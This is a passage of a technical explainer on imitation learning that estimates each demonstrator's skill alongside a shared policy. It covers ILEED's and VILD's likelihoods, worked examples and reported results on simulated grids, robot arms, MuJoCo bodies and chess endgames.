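# Estimating each demonstrator's skill while learning from all of them

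## Learning from demonstrators of unequal skill

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. For example, a person steers a robot arm by remote control to put a square nut on a rod, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands. Engineers then use a hundred or so of these recordings to train a program to do the task without the person. They like this approach because they don't have to write a formula for what counts as doing the task well, which is surprisingly hard for many tasks.

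But a large collection needs many people, and some are better at the task than others. Robomimic, a public collection of robot demonstrations often used in this literature, has six operators on the nut task, and its makers labelled two of them "better", two "okay" and two "worse". Collections often lack such labels, but they can easily record who gave each demonstration, and one family of statistical models builds on that. Each demonstrator gets a hidden number (or a short list of numbers) for skill, and the fitting procedure estimates those numbers together with the behaviour itself. The founding models are VILD, introduced in *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019), and ILEED, introduced in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022). In chess, for example, a database of games shows who played each one, and even without ratings,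 the moves carry some evidence of each player's skill.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

A state is the situation at one moment as the learner gets to see it: for the robot arm, the positions of the gripper and the nut. An action is what the demonstrator does next, say moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "At this fork, go left 70% of the time" is a complete policy for a world with one state. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a demonstrator is the person or program that produced it. (Programs count because many experiments use software agents with deliberate handicaps, so that the experimenter knows the true skill.)

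Behavioural cloning treats imitation as predicting the recorded action from the state. It usually uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Suppose a walker reached the same fork ten times and went left seven times. A policy that goes left with probability p gives that record a probability proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³, which is largest at p = 0.7. So with a single state, the cloned policy takes each action as often as it appears in the record. In practice, policies are usually neural networks that share their parameters across states, so what they learn at one fork also changes their behaviour at similar forks.

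Good prediction does not guarantee good performance. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that whether a robot finishes a task depends on the physical effects of its actions, so a plausible-looking sequence of actions is not enough. A cloned policy's errors can compound when a small mistake takes the robot into a state that no demonstrator visited, where its next prediction is worse.

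Inverse reinforcement learning first looks for a reward function, a score for states and actions, that would explain the demonstrator's behavior. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate this with a person who walks around a rug to reach a goal on a grid. That single path is evidence against any reward function that makes stepping on the rug good or reaching the goal bad. A program can then use the reward function it finds to work out its own policy, including for starting points that no demonstrator tried.

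### What pooling does

Now put two people's records in one pile and forget whose is whose. Beliaev and colleagues give a small example with three possible actions. In a certain state the good demonstrator chooses them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the weak one with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Given equal amounts of data from both, cloning counts the actions and arrives at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With ten such weak demonstrators for every good one, the probability of the first action falls to 0.44. Tangkaratt and colleagues state the general point: a learner that ignores identity fits a policy that "averages over decisions of all demonstrators". (The average is over probabilities. The robot does not have to perform some halfway movement.)

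In simulation, imitating good and bad actions alike greatly reduced performance. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, built six demonstrators for a simulated four-legged robot by mixing the actions of a fully trained policy with those of an early, clumsy version of it. The demonstrators' share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%, and about half of all the actions were good. The team then trained a policy with generative adversarial imitation learning, a standard algorithm that rewards a policy for behaviour that a classifier cannot tell from the demonstrations. The policy earned a reward of 5,660 when trained on the good actions alone, but only 1,387, about a quarter as much, when trained on all the actions, which gave it roughly twice the data.

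With human operators the picture is much less stark. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, trained cloning policies on robomimic's nut task. With 100 demonstrations from the better pair, the policy succeeded within 25 seconds in 55% of trials, against 35% with 100 from the worse pair. Allow 100 seconds, however, and the figures become 57% and 52%. On this task, being a worse operator mostly meant being slow. (On a second task, moving a can between bins, most of the gap survived the longer limit.)

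Mixing the two groups half and half required 13% more demonstrations than expected from their separate values. At 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, the policy trained on the mixed set succeeded in 47% of trials, less often than the policy trained only on the worse pair did.

Weaker demonstrations can still be useful. In the same experiments, adding 40 worse demonstrations to 40 better ones helped as much as adding about 18 better ones. Beliaev and colleagues report that a cloning baseline succeeded 78% of the time when trained on all six robomimic operators and 66% when trained on the better two, though the six operators supplied three times as much data. Selecting demonstrations by quality can also hurt performance. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that quality measures improved results on mixed sets but worsened them on a task where the higher-quality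 demonstrations taught a brittle strategy. Estimating skill is attractive because it might preserve the useful part of everyone's data.

One result from Guo and colleagues should temper that hope. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on a single better operator beat a policy trained on both better operators together. The two operators had the same label, so the combined policy probably did worse because their styles differed, which a skill number can't represent.

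### The general model

Nearly every model in this family has the same three parts. There is a shared policy or a shared reward, with parameters θ, that supposedly lies behind everyone's behaviour. There is a skill parameter zᵢ for each demonstrator i. And there is a rule that combines the two into a probability for each action:

P(action | state, θ, zᵢ)

Joint estimation then looks for the θ and the z's that make the whole collection most probable:

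L(θ, z₁, …, zₘ) = ∏ᵢ ∏ P(a | s, θ, zᵢ)

The first product runs over the m demonstrators, and the second over all the state–action pairs (s, a) that demonstrator i recorded. In practice, software adds the logarithms of the probabilities, because the product of thousands of probabilities is too small for a computer to represent. Behavioural cloning is the special case in which every demonstrator has full skill.

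In the simplest rule for a task with a fixed list of actions, the demonstrator follows the shared policy with probability z and otherwise picks an action at random. If the shared policy is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the good demonstrator above has z = 1 and the weak one has z = 1/7, because following the policy one time in seven and picking at random otherwise gives exactly (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

This required no labels. With separate skills, the average log-probability of a recorded action is −0.86, against −0.95 for the pooled policy. Because likelihoods multiply, a thousand recorded actions are about e⁸⁶ times as probable with separate skills as under the pooled policy. Beliaev and colleagues prove more generally that if the model correctly describes how people err, it always fits better than cloning does, unless all the demonstrators behave identically.

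### The Boltzmann rule

Random guessing treats every mistake alike. People more often make small mistakes than disastrous ones, and the Boltzmann choice rule builds that in. Let Q(s, a) be the value of an action, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it. Then

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows towards infinity the best action becomes certain.

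With two actions, a demonstrator picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), which depends on the actions' values only through their difference Δ. If the difference is 1, a demonstrator with β = 1 picks the better action 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. If the difference is 0.1, the demonstrator with β = 3 picks it only 57% of the time, which seems reasonable because the choice makes little difference. With three actions worth 2, 1 and 0, a demonstrator with β = 1 picks them with probabilities 67%, 24% and 9%.

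Psychologists, economists and AI researchers have all used the Boltzmann rule, and Jeon and colleagues offer a justification for it. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best possible reward on average, the Boltzmann rule is the distribution that assumes the least beyond that. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. The rule becomes a model of unequal skill when each person has their own β and everyone shares the same values. Xu and Ji (2026) take this approach in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* to score people's ability from their moves in puzzles and educational games.

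Doubling every value and halving every β changes no choice probability, so we cannot tell from the records alone whether a group is highly rational about small stakes or careless about large ones. Xu and Ji fix the scale by convention, dividing all values by a measure of their typical size in the data.

The guessing rule has a similar ambiguity. A shared policy of (1, 0, 0) with skills of 0.7 and 0.1 fits the two demonstrators above exactly as well as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) with skills of 1 and 1/7. The ratio of the skills is seven to one in both cases, so these estimates are more reliable for comparing demonstrators than for measuring any one demonstrator's absolute skill.

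### Which comes first, the skill or the policy?

Judging each demonstrator's skill requires knowing the right policy, but finding that policy requires knowing which demonstrators to trust. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) faced the same problem in *Learning From Crowds* with radiologists who disagreed about scans, and called it a "chicken-and-egg problem". The solution is to start with a rough guess, then alternate between improving the skill estimates and the policy.

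Suppose A, B and C each pass the same ten forks once, and nobody knows the right turns. All three agree at three forks. A differs from the other two at one fork, B at two and C at four. The provisional policy starts as the majority's choice at every fork. A matches it 9 times out of 10, B 8 times and C 6 times. Under the guessing rule, someone with skill z takes the right one of two turns with probability (1 + z)/2, so the first skill estimates are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2.

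The next step updates the policy using those skill estimates. At the fork where A disagreed with B and C, A's choice carries odds of 9 to 1. B's carries 4 to 1 and C's 1.5 to 1, which multiply to 6 to 1 for the other turn. A's odds are higher, so the policy switches to A's choice. Rescoring the demonstrators against the new policy gives A 10 out of 10, B 7 and C 5, for skills of 1, 0.4 and 0. Another round changes nothing, so the procedure stops.

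The likelihood rose along the way, as the method guarantees, but that doesn't show that A is the expert. If we take B's ten choices as the policy instead, B scores 10, A scores 7, C does no better than chance, and the likelihood is exactly the same. Ten forks are not enough to tell whether A or B is the expert, and the procedure picked A only because it started from a majority vote.

Raykar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their alternating method, expectation-maximisation, gives each uncertain answer a probability instead of the firm verdict used in the example. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the method may settle on a local maximum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists. They suggest running it several times from different starting points. They also allow a prior, a starting belief about each person that a few lucky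 agreements cannot overturn.

Xu and Ji similarly alternate between two updates. They hold the shared values fixed and update each person's β separately, then hold the β's fixed and take a few steps to update the values. Their prior pulls each β towards the group, which statisticians call shrinkage.

ILEED updates the policy and all the skills at once instead of taking turns. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the likelihood, then adjusts them all together. This calculation also weights the demonstrators by skill. Where the policy is undecided between two actions, a record from someone with z = 0.2 has one fifth as much effect on it as a record from someone with z = 1. ILEED can also get stuck at a local maximum.

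### From labels to demonstrations

The idea came from models of annotator error. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimated how often individual observers err in compiling patient records when the true answer is not available. *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) modelled each person labelling images with a vector of strengths, and ILEED adapts that form.

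Skill is harder to estimate from demonstrations than from labels. A project can show the same image to forty annotators, but two demonstrators may rarely encounter the same state. The ten shared forks in the example above were a simplification. Each action also changes what comes next, so a novice's early slip can lead to situations the expert never meets, where their actions can't be compared. And while an image of a bird usually has one correct label, a walker can often pass an obstacle equally well on either side. A model of this kind may therefore underestimate the skill of an expert who takes the less popular side.

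## Skill as noise around a shared policy

ILEED and VILD assume that everyone is attempting the same good behaviour, and that less skilled people deviate from it at random. In ILEED, an unskilled person often acts without regard to the good policy. In VILD, everyone chooses a good action, but an unskilled person carries it out inaccurately. Both models can give each person one fixed level of skill. ILEED can also let skill vary with the state, but Beliaev and colleagues found that this brought no improvement in three of their four experiments.

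### ILEED's likelihood

For a task with a fixed list of actions, ILEED uses the guessing rule described earlier. Person i has a skill ρᵢ between 0 and 1, and takes action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, i) = ρᵢ·π(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ)/|A|

where π is the shared policy and |A| is the number of actions. Maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the recorded actions:

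L(θ, ρ) = −(1/|D|) Σᵢ Σ log[ρᵢ·π_θ(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ)/|A|]

Here |D| is the total number of recorded actions, and the inner sum runs over those of person i.

The term (1 − ρᵢ)/|A| gives every action a minimum probability, which limits how much a single action can add to the loss. In behavioural cloning, a recorded action to which the policy gives almost no probability adds an enormous amount to the loss, so the policy has to give some probability to every mistake in the data. In ILEED with four actions, a stray action adds at most 1.6 if the demonstrator has ρ = 0.2, and at most 3.7 if ρ = 0.9. The policy can therefore give stray actions almost no probability, and this adds less to the loss when they come from unskilled demonstrators.

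If every ρ is 1, the minimum disappears and only log π_θ(a | s) remains, which is the loss for behavioural cloning.

If the records really do come from a shared policy and a set of skills, no other combination of policy and skills can have a lower loss than the true one. The average log-probability of any random event is highest when the prediction equals the true probability, which is why 0.7 was the best prediction for the walker who went left seven times in ten. The true policy and true skills together give the correct probabilities for everyone's behaviour in every state. The proof by Beliaev and colleagues assumes that the network can represent the true policy and that every demonstrator has some chance of visiting every state. It concerns the expected loss, so it describes what happens with unlimited data.

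However, other combinations of policy and skills can fit the demonstrations as well as the true one, as in the earlier example with two people. The proof shows that every such alternative is a flatter or sharper version of the true policy, with everyone's skill multiplied by the same factor to compensate. Flattening the policy raises the skills, which can't exceed 1, and sharpening it lowers the probabilities of the less likely actions, which can't fall below 0. So with one skill value per person, the true policy is the only solution if at least one demonstrator is perfect and the policy gives some action zero probability in some state. Even without those conditions, the policies that fit equally well all rank the actions in the same order, so a robot that always takes the most probable action will behave the same way under any of them.

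Robots usually need continuous actions, such as how far to move a gripper, so ILEED's shared policy is a mixture of several Gaussians (bell curves), each centred on a plausible movement. The model divides each variance by ρ, so low skill widens the curves without moving their centres. Someone with ρ = 0.25 has four times the variance of someone with ρ = 1, and so twice the typical error. When the program fits the centre of a single curve, that person's records count a quarter as much. The ambiguity is worse here than with a list of actions, because halving both the policy's variance and everyone's ρ leaves the predicted actions unchanged, and this can be repeated without limit.

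### How much each person's choice counts

Suppose there are four actions, north, south, east and west, and exactly one is correct in each state. Ann has ρ = 0.9, Ben has 0.4 and Cara has 0.2. Ann follows the policy 90% of the time and guesses correctly in a quarter of the remaining cases, so she is correct 92.5% of the time. Ben is correct 55% of the time and Cara 40%.

Ann takes the right action 92.5% of the time and each wrong action 2.5% of the time, so when she chooses an action, the odds that it is right go up by a factor of 92.5/2.5 = 37. The factor is 55/15, or about 3.7, for Ben and 40/20 = 2 for Cara.

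In some state, Ann goes north while Ben and Cara go east. Ann's choice multiplies the odds for north by 37, and Ben's and Cara's together multiply the odds for east by 7.3, so north is ahead by about 5 to 1. It would take three people like Ben, or six like Cara, to outweigh Ann. Cloning instead follows the majority and gives east a probability of 67%, because two of the three went that way.

ILEED gives less extreme odds because its policy can mix several actions, whereas the odds of 5 to 1 assume that only one is correct. If we hold the skills fixed and fit a policy to these three choices alone, north gets 52% and east 48%.

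In general, a person's choice multiplies the odds by 1 + |A|ρ/(1 − ρ), which grows with the number of actions. If there were 100 actions, Ben and Cara would overrule Ann by about 2 to 1, because two people guessing at random would rarely pick the same one. Giving agreement this much weight is sensible only if people's mistakes are random. Two novices may both cut the same corner, and the model would then treat their shared mistake as strong evidence that cutting the corner is correct.

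The weights matter most when each state has few records. Random mistakes fall equally on all actions, so they reduce the correct action's lead without changing which action is most common. If Ann, Ben and Cara each visited a state a thousand times, the correct action would make up about 62.5% of their choices, and each wrong one about 12.5%. Cloning would then find the correct action too, if the program always took the most probable one.

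### ILEED in simulated worlds

Beliaev and colleagues first tested ILEED in MiniGrid, a collection of small simulated grids in which an agent sees only part of its surroundings. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, minus a small penalty for each step. In Empty, the agent walks to a green square. In Lava, it has to go through a gap in a strip of lava. In Obstacles, hitting something ends the episode with a large penalty. In Unlock, the agent has to fetch a key and open a door.

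In each world, the ten demonstrators followed a good trained policy, but with some of its actions replaced by random ones. Cloning and ILEED were each fitted from 20 fresh starts per trial, and the fit with the highest likelihood was kept for each method. The table gives average rewards over 20 trials, with cloning first and ILEED second.

| Demonstrators | Empty | Lava | Obstacles | Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
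| One with ρ = 0.99, nine with 0.01 | 0.81, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.18, 0.91 | 0.15, 0.57 |
| Five with 0.99, five with 0.01 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.66, 0.94 | 0.75, 0.81 |
| Ten with 0.99 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.63, 0.94 | 0.49, 0.79 |
| Evenly spread from 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.79, 0.78 |

ILEED did better than cloning in eight of the sixteen comparisons, tied in seven and did very slightly worse in one. Its largest gain was on Obstacles when only one demonstrator in ten was competent, where it earned a reward of 0.91 and cloning earned 0.18.

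In Lava, the demonstrators' random mistakes did little harm to the cloned policy. With one competent demonstrator in ten, the group followed the good policy only about 11% of the time. An agent that acted the same way would earn about 0.05, but the cloned policy earned 0.95, evidently because it took the most probable action, which was still the correct one.

In the row with ten good demonstrators, ILEED still beat cloning on Obstacles by 0.94 to 0.63. Telling the demonstrators apart can't explain this, because there was nobody to discount. ILEED may have benefited from being able to ignore the 1% of actions that were random, or cloning may have had trouble with training because the networks were tiny, with four units in the hidden layer. Cloning did better with the evenly spread group, even though that group followed the good policy only half the time. So some of ILEED's advantage on Obstacles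 probably has little to do with estimating skill.

### Restarts and local optima

In a separate test, Beliaev and colleagues measured how often ILEED's policy outperformed the demonstrator programs it had learned from. In each of 100 trials, they collected 1,000 state–action pairs from ten demonstrators with random noise levels. With 20 restarts, ILEED beat the best demonstrator every time on Empty, 95% of the time on Lava, 29% of the time on Obstacles and never on Unlock. ILEED can beat the best demonstrator because even that demonstrator makes some random mistakes, which the shared policy leaves out.

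Without restarts, the results were much worse. On Obstacles, a single fit beat the *average* demonstrator in only 37% of trials. Keeping the best of five fits raised this to 77%, and the best of 20 to 84%. Restarting changes only where the search begins, so many of the single fits must have stopped at poor local optima. The likelihood was useful for choosing which fit to keep, which matters because the true reward is unknown in real applications.

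But ILEED did no better on Obstacles with more restarts. It beat the best demonstrator 31% of the time with five restarts and 29% with 20. Either the search still missed the best solution, or the solution with the highest likelihood didn't have the highest reward, which can easily happen with so little data.

The zero on Unlock has another explanation. The policy behind the demonstrations has no memory and gets stuck in certain states, and a few random actions help it to escape. It earned 0.87 on its own and 0.90 when 10% of its actions were random. So ILEED could have recovered the shared policy perfectly and still lost to a slightly noisy demonstrator. Skill in this model means closeness to the shared policy, which here was not quite the same thing as doing the task well. (Local optima probably hurt on Unlock too, since ILEED failed to beat even the average demonstrator in 41% of trials.)

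### ILEED with human demonstrators

For Robomimic's nut task, called Square, Beliaev and colleagues added a skill value for each operator to an existing cloning program. This value scaled the width of the policy's Gaussians. The program used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier moments in the task. They compared their success rates with those the Robomimic study had published for the same program without skill values.

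| Operators in the data | Cloning (%) | ILEED (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| Okay | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Better | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Worse and better | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Okay and better | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| All six | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Mean | 61.6 | 66.4 |

ILEED does better on average by almost five percentage points. It gained about seven points when both operators had the same label, about four with two pairs of operators, and nothing with all six. If the gain came from telling good operators from bad ones, it should instead be largest when the data contain both.

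The amount of data may explain this. Each pair supplied 100 demonstrations, so the gain shrank as the data grew, which is expected if weights matter most when demonstrations are few. Chance may also have contributed, because each figure averages only three training runs, and the standard deviation across runs within one setting was as high as seven points. ILEED may also model bad operators incorrectly. Guo and colleagues found that the worse operators on this task were mostly slow. Slow operators make consistently small movements, which a wider Gaussian around the good movement doesn't describe.

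ILEED also did somewhat better than cloning at chess. The researchers took games from Lichess, an online chess site, and kept only endgames with just kings and pawns. They grouped the players into fifths by rating and treated each fifth as one demonstrator. The chess engine Stockfish scored the learned policies' moves. ILEED lost the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move, compared with 4.00 for cloning and 12.30 for random play. Even ILEED's loss is very large, but neither program knew the rules or could practise.

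### VILD's model of inaccurate execution

In VILD, person k intends a good action a but executes a somewhat different action u. The distribution of u is Gaussian, centred on a, with a covariance Cₖ specific to that person. In practice, Cₖ is a list of variances, one for each dimension of the action, such as each joint of a leg. A skilled person has small variances. The records contain u but not a, and the next state depends on u.

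The simplest way to use this idea would be to fit a policy for the intended actions directly, much as ILEED does. Tangkaratt and colleagues expected such a policy to suffer from compounding errors, so VILD learns a reward function r instead. It then trains a policy by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in a simulator, so the policy gets practice in the states that its own mistakes lead to. The starting point is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method in which the probability of a path grows exponentially with its total reward. VILD gives each recorded step the score

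∫ exp(r(s, a)) · N(u; a, Cₖ) da

where N is the Gaussian density. The integral runs over every action that the person might have intended. A recorded action gets a high score if there are high-reward actions near it, and for a person with large variances, "near" covers a wider range.

For example, suppose the learned reward peaks at a force of 10 and implies that intended forces have a variance of 1. Someone pushes with a force of 14. If this person's noise has a variance of 0.25, the best guess is that they intended 13.2. If it has a variance of 4, the best guess is 10.8. The push is therefore stronger evidence that the reward function needs to change when it comes from the more precise person, since the same push from the less precise person looks mostly like a slip.

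As in ILEED, the overall level of skill is ambiguous. Adding the same amount to everyone's variance and narrowing the reward's peak to match would leave the predicted actions unchanged.

### The variational bound

Maximum likelihood requires two totals that are too hard to compute for a realistic robot. One is the integral above, over all the actions a person might have intended. The other is over every path the model could produce, and the program divides scores by it to get probabilities. VILD approximates both with a *variational* method, which replaces a hard total with an easier optimisation problem.

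VILD trains a network to estimate the intended action from the state, the executed action and the person's identity. It uses these estimates to calculate a value that never exceeds the logarithm of the true total. This limit follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For example, the natural logarithm of the average of 1 and 100 is 3.9, while the average of their natural logarithms is 2.3. Better estimates bring the value closer to the logarithm of the true total, so VILD improves the estimates by raising this value.

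The same method works for the paths, with the policy in place of the guesses. The lower bound is now the policy's expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Maximizing this bound is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and its solution is the policy the user wanted.

However, dividing by the total over paths means subtracting its logarithm. The program therefore adjusts the policy to minimise an objective and adjusts everything else to maximise it. The reward function changes to give the demonstrators' inferred intentions more reward than the policy's current actions, and the policy changes to collect more of the new reward. If the policy is not yet very good, the program subtracts too little and overestimates the likelihood. Tangkaratt and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are only approximately right when the networks are too limited or the training gets stuck.

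### A penalty on large variances

The resulting objective penalizes the gap between an executed action and the guessed intention by (u − a)²/2c, where c is the person's variance in that dimension. Making c very large shrinks this penalty to almost nothing. If the squared gap averages 4, the average penalty is 2 when c = 1 but only 0.02 when c = 100. Doing this for everyone would imply that all the demonstrators were hopeless and that their actions carried no information.

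A Gaussian likelihood normally prevents this, because a wider bell curve is also lower, which lowers the log-likelihood by ½ log c. In VILD's derivation, this term appears in both bounds and cancels, because the bound for the paths uses the same tiny execution error for everyone, whatever their estimated variance. A small penalty on large variances remains, but it is too weak to prevent the problem.

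Tangkaratt and colleagues therefore add the missing penalty back by hand. With it, the total penalty in the example is 2 at c = 1, 1.2 at c = 4 and 2.3 at c = 100. The minimum is at c = 4, which equals the average squared gap, as a variance should.

### Sampling that favours skilled demonstrators

Each round of training runs the current policy in the simulator, then updates the guessed intentions, the variances, the reward function and the policy. For the reward update, VILD draws more demonstrations from people whose estimated skill is currently higher, picking each person with probability proportional to the sum of their inverse variances. If one person has a variance of 0.1 and another has a variance of 1, the first supplies about 91% of the draws.

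This is a form of importance sampling, a standard technique for sampling informative cases more often. Normally, weights then cancel out the change in frequency, so each person's total influence stays the same. VILD caps the weights at 1, so the imprecise person doesn't regain their full influence. In the example, they have less than a fifth of the precise person's influence on the reward. The cap biases the estimate, but the bias is useful because it favors the more precise person.

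### How VILD's policies performed

Tangkaratt and colleagues tested VILD on four bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, the two-legged Walker2d and Humanoid. They trained a good policy for each body and created ten demonstrators by adding Gaussian noise to the policy's actions, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1. The table gives total rewards. Its last column shows the best of the earlier reinforcement-learning-based methods compared, none of which models skill.

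| Body | Best demonstrator | VILD, favouring the skilled | VILD, equal sampling | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,311 | 4,559 | 1,848 | 1,244 |
| Ant | 3,985 | 3,719 | 1,426 | 1,417 |
| Walker2d | 4,651 | 3,470 | 2,132 | 1,795 |
| Humanoid | 5,220 | 3,781 | 4,840 | 4,274 |

On the first three bodies, the full version of VILD scored roughly two to four times as high as the best earlier method, though it beat the best demonstrator only on HalfCheetah. Most of the gain came from the sampling. Without it, VILD did no better on Ant than a method that ignores skill. If the estimated variances matched the true ones, about 95% of the samples would come from the most precise of the ten demonstrators. The variances seem to have helped mainly by identifying whose demonstrations to use, and much less by correcting for errors in the others.

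On Humanoid, however, equal sampling did better. Many of the demonstrators were good despite the noise, so there was little to gain from sampling mostly from a few of them. The one whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.4 scored 5,220, more than the noise-free policy. The conference version of the work, *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2020), reports that most methods were statistically indistinguishable on Humanoid.

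To test VILD on noise that violates its model, the 2019 experiments included a second set of demonstrators whose errors grew over time and with the size of the action. The full version's score dropped only slightly on three of the bodies and rose on Humanoid, and it was the highest on all four. With equal sampling, VILD scored lower than an earlier method on every body except Walker2d. The 2020 paper adds a spacecraft-landing task, Lunar Lander, with noise added to the policy's parameters instead of its actions. VILD did well there with skilled-first sampling and less well without it. Tangkaratt and colleagues suggest that this sampling protects against a wrong noise model because it pushes the reward function to give high values to the skilled demonstrators' behaviour. That protection still requires the estimated variances to rank the demonstrators roughly correctly.

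The MuJoCo tests also included the simpler approach that VILD avoids, which fits a policy and the demonstrators' variances without a simulator. It learned better from mixed demonstrators than plain cloning did, but performed far worse than VILD, and on Humanoid it never improved on its untrained starting point. This method is similar to ILEED's version for continuous actions, and Pan and colleagues later found ILEED little better than cloning on similar bodies. However, VILD needed up to five million steps of practice in a simulator, while ILEED needs only the recorded demonstrations. That requirement rules VILD out where no good simulator exists and practice on the real machine is slow or dangerous.

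There is less evidence from human demonstrators. Tangkaratt and colleagues used about 5,000 state–action pairs from a crowdsourced collection in which people steered a simulated robot arm towards an object. After five million practice steps, VILD with skilled-first sampling clearly beat the methods that treat all demonstrations alike. The researchers also compared it with InfoGAIL, an earlier method that learns several styles of behaviour at once. When they used InfoGAIL's best style, VILD only matched it. They picked that style using the true reward, which someone with an unlabelled collection would not know. Even with its best style, InfoGAIL alternated between good and poor performance during training. VILD with equal sampling did worse than InfoGAIL even when the researchers averaged InfoGAIL's results over all its styles.

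## Skill that differs from one situation to another

A household robot might learn from one person who washes dishes well but vacuums badly, and another who does the reverse. If the robot estimated a single skill number for each person, it would rate both as mediocre and learn each chore from an even mix of good and bad demonstrations. Beliaev and colleagues designed ILEED to let each person's skill ρ vary with the state.

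### Two vectors instead of one number

For each state s, ILEED has a short list of numbers, f(s), for how much each ability matters there. For each person i, it has a list of the same length, ωᵢ, for how strong that person is in each ability. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

ρ(s, i) = σ(f(s)·ωᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

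The result takes the place of the fixed skill in the likelihood described above.

Suppose the first ability is dishwashing and the second is vacuuming. When washing dishes, f = (1, 0), so someone with ω = (3, −2) has a total of 3 and a skill of 0.95. When vacuuming, f = (0, 1), so the same person has a total of −2 and a skill of 0.12. In a state where both abilities matter, f = (1, 1), so the total is 1 and the skill is 0.73. Strength in one ability therefore makes up for weakness in the other, which is wrong for many tasks. For example, someone who can't find the key to a locked door can't get through it, even if they can walk well.

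A neural network calculates f(s) from the state, and the fitting procedure adjusts this network together with the policy and the ω's. Because nobody gives the program a list of abilities, the entries of f(s) need not match anything we would recognise as an ability.

A second loss helps to shape the state vectors. A small network g takes the current state vector and the action, and predicts the next state vector. Training reduces the average of

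D(g(f(s), a), f(s′))

where s′ is the next recorded state and D measures the distance between the prediction and the actual vector. Beliaev and colleagues adapted this from DeepMDP, an earlier reinforcement learning method. They hoped it would give similar states similar vectors, so that evidence about someone's skill in one state would carry over to others like it. The loss can't do this alone, because giving every state the same vector would make the predictions perfect and useless. The likelihood has to keep the vectors apart. In the grid worlds of the previous section, where each demonstrator had a fixed skill, adding this loss made almost no difference.

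### Three states and two demonstrators

Beliaev and colleagues illustrate the model with three states, three actions and two people. The first person is perfect in states 1 and 2, and the second is perfect in states 2 and 3.

| State | f(s) | Good policy | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
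| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |

ILEED can fit this perfectly with ω = (50, −1.79) for the first person and (−1.79, 50) for the second. A total of 50 gives a skill of practically 1, and a total of −1.79 gives 1/7. In state 2, both people have a total of about 48, so their skill is also practically 1. Cloning instead averages the two people in states 1 and 3. The average log-probability of an action is −0.807 for ILEED and −0.865 for cloning.

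State 1 has the same ambiguity as the earlier two-person example. The policy (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) with skills of 1 and 1/7 fits exactly as well as the sharper policy (1, 0, 0) with skills of 0.7 and 0.1. Data from state 2 distinguishes between these two explanations, which no amount of data from state 1 could do.

The behavior in state 2 rules out the sharper policy. If that policy were right, the first person would need a skill of 0.7 in state 1, which means a first ability of 0.85. In state 3, this person is one seventh as skilled as the second person, whose skill can't exceed 1. The first person's skill there is therefore at most 1/7, and their second ability is at most −1.79. Skill in state 2 depends on the sum of the two abilities, which is at most −0.94, so the first person's skill there is at most 0.28. They would guess at random at least 72% of the time and take the first action in at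 least about 24% of visits, but neither person ever takes that action in state 2.

A much smaller error also has a visible effect. If the policy in state 1 had 0.805 instead of 0.8, the first person's skill there would fall to 0.99. By the same steps, this person would take the first action in about 2% of visits to state 2.

### When the true policy is the only solution

If each demonstrator's skill is the same in every state, a policy that is flatter or sharper than the true one can fit the demonstrations equally well only if a single factor rescales everyone's skill in every state. If skill can vary by state, the factor can too, so many more wrong policies can fit equally well.

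The state vectors can remove this freedom by linking the states. In the example, state 2's vector is the sum of the other two, so nobody's skills in states 1 and 3 can change without affecting their skill in state 2. Beliaev and colleagues' Lemma 3.4 generalises this. Suppose that we know the true state vectors, and that each state's vector is a weighted sum of some others: f(s₀) = α₁f(s₁) + … + αᵣf(sᵣ). A false solution that divides everyone's skill in state sₖ by a factor Cₖ would then have to satisfy

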